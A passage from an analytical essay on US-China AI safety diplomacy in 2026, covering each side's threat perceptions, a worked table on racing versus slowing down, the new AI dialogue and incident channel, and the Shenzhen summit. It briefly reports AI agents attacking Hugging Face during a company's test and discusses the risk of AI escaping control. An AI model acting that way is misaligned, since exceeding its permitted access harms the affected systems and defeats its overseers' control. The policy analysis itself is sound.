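That is partly true, since American companies have the most capable models. But using AI can also help advance it. The first part of AI Plus covers scientific discovery and automated research and engineering, and a country that automates research in general could use the same tools to improve AI. The alleged copying of American models also suggests that Beijing wants similar capabilities, even if it talks about them less.

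Much of this is the American leading-state view with the countries reversed. Bessent says the real threat to safety is another nation setting the global standard, and Chen complains about countries that monopolise standards. Each side suspects the other of using talk of safety to win, and each wants to protect itself by making faster progress at home.

The American and Chinese versions call for different policies because the United States is ahead. Americans who hold the leading-state view want to restrict access to chips and models, while Chinese officials call for open-source AI and an end to technology controls, which would help China catch up. Chinese complaints are mostly about monopoly and exclusion, so they are closer to Anthropic's fear of losing influence than to Aschenbrenner's fear of a permanent dictatorship. But Chen, like many Americans, thinks a foreign power with better AI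 could undermine his country's political system.

### Why fear might not lead to a deal

Chinese leaders could worry a great deal about losing control of AI and still not want to negotiate. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that the party would of course dislike an uncontrollable AI that undermined its rule. But he called it "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing would see this as an international problem that needs a negotiated solution, particularly when Beijing thinks it is at a disadvantage.

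Beijing could try to deal with the danger alone. China already regulates the release of advanced models, and Chen wants more supervision of this kind. If a government believes its own companies are under control and American ones are reckless, as Zhong's commentary implies, it will conclude that the Americans should change their behaviour. Acting alone would not protect China from an American AI that escaped, but a leader who thinks mainly about domestic order might give that risk little weight.

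Inspections are another obstacle. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told Infobae that Beijing sees AI safety as a matter of rivalry rather than a shared humanitarian mission. He read Chen's article as a warning that China would never trade its political security or control of its data for an international safety agreement. If he is right, China could agree to exchange information but would find it very hard to let American inspectors into its data centres, as MIRI's treaty requires.

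Chan is more hopeful. He told the Los Angeles Times that China seems increasingly willing to discuss an agreement as it appears to fall behind. He also said that Chinese officials are growing more concerned about losing control and are watching American incidents such as the Hugging Face attack "very closely".

Remler thinks being behind makes China less likely to want a deal, while Chan thinks it may make a deal more attractive. Both can be right, depending on what China expects to happen without a deal. As before, let *v* be the value Beijing puts on a safe American victory, on a scale where its own victory is worth 1 and loss of control is worth 0. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk of losing control is 10 percent in a joint slowdown and 30 percent in a race.

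| China's chance of leading after a slowdown | China's chance of leading after a race | China should prefer to race if |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | *v* is below −1 |
| 30% | 50% | *v* is below 0.29 |
| 30% | 20% | *v* is below −1.9 |

In the first row, China gives up nothing by slowing down, so it should accept a slowdown unless it thinks an American victory would be far worse than losing control. In the second, a slowdown preserves the American lead, while a race would give China an even chance of winning. This is Remler's case, and a government that shared Chen's view of the United States might well choose to race. In the third, China expects to lose the race anyway and should accept the slowdown, which is how Chan's case could work. The danger of losing control is the same in all three rows, so China cannot decide whether to accept a slowdown on the basis of that danger alone.

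Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. That supports Remler. Chen's call for more work on chips also fits a government that has not given up. Anthropic would say that tighter export controls could change China's mind. In this example, the controls would help if they moved China from the second row to the third. But they also bear out Chen's complaint about American monopoly, which lowers *v*. In the second row, a lower *v* makes a deal less likely, and China may stay there for years before it accepts that it cannot win.

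Chan's optimism has limits too. He calls a "grand bargain" or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He also says that Trump can approve talks more easily because he is confident in the American lead. That confidence helps explain why the two governments are talking, but it also gives Trump little reason to agree to stop.

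### How much public statements reveal

An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Chen's article accurately reflects the private thinking of Xi's government on the growing risks of AI. This is useful evidence, but it comes from one unnamed person whose government was deciding whether to negotiate. What it shows also depends on which risks the official meant. If Chen's list matches their private thinking, Chinese leaders are mainly worried about subversion, hacking and American technology controls.

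Public statements are most informative when the speaker risks something by making them. A Chinese diplomat risks nothing by saying that American companies are reckless, or by telling a foreign audience that China wants to keep AI under human control. Hu's admission, in Chinese and in the state press, that China's own testing has gaps is more informative. Zhong's commentary also has some weight, because party officials read Qiushi to learn what they are supposed to think, and after reading it they would take loss of control seriously. But Zhong could discuss the danger freely because an American company had caused the incident. An official account of a similar failure at a Chinese laboratory would be much stronger evidence.

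The same caution applies to statements that seem hostile, because Beijing may denounce a proposal in public to improve its bargaining position. Trump has called the danger of AI a hoax while his officials prepared to discuss it with China. A Chinese analyst who relied only on Trump's speeches would miss the administration's licensing system, and Americans who read only the Global Times could make a similar mistake.

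### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold talks on AI. Their officials were supposed to meet at least once before the leaders' September summit in Washington. A week before the summit, Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said this looked "entirely unlikely", according to the Los Angeles Times. At the summit, according to the Chinese account cited in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The leaders then agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

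The governments gave the dialogue different names. China's foreign ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue" and said its purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Chinese state media kept using the term "artificial intelligence".

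Trump uses "superintelligence" for all AI, including today's chatbots, so the American name for the talks does not mean that they are about superintelligence in the sense used by MIRI or Bostrom. The word "benefits" in the Chinese description may matter more, since it gives Beijing an opening to bring up access to technology. A commentary from China Economic Net, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), welcomed the dialogue as a way to control risks and also criticised technology barriers and zero-sum thinking.

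An incident channel would let one government tell the other that, for example, an AI agent had broken into a hospital's computers by accident, without orders from anyone. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government notifies the other. He thinks each would probably need technical staff for this. The channel would be useful even to governments that rank the dangers as Bessent and Chen do, because neither wants to start a conflict over a machine's mistake, so setting one up would not show that either government puts loss of control first.

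It is unclear whether the channel was working by the autumn. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, told CCTV News that he understood it was already running. But in November Bessent still spoke of an agreement to establish it, and The Straits Times expected the leaders to work on the idea at their next meeting, in Shenzhen. Officials discussed in October whether AI cooperation could be one of that meeting's results, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

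Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese account of the talks included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, and the United States had not yet published its own when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

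Bessent later told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on AI. Asked what "minimal" meant, Trump said they had not discussed definitions.

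If the military promise holds, it would reduce one danger of relying on AI. But it covers how governments use AI that obeys them, and it would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face during a company's test. The leaders also moved no closer to a slowdown. At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in the same city, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, says in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That description is fair, since Trump said after the trip both that the two countries could build safeguards together and that "whoever wins SI wins". Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, is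 equally suspicious of Beijing, saying in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that the party's goal was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking".

Some American specialists had modest expectations for the Shenzhen talks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim was for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Bessent had also expected the two sides to share methods for testing models, but early accounts of the meeting don't mention this. A new American rule limiting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, and China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures.
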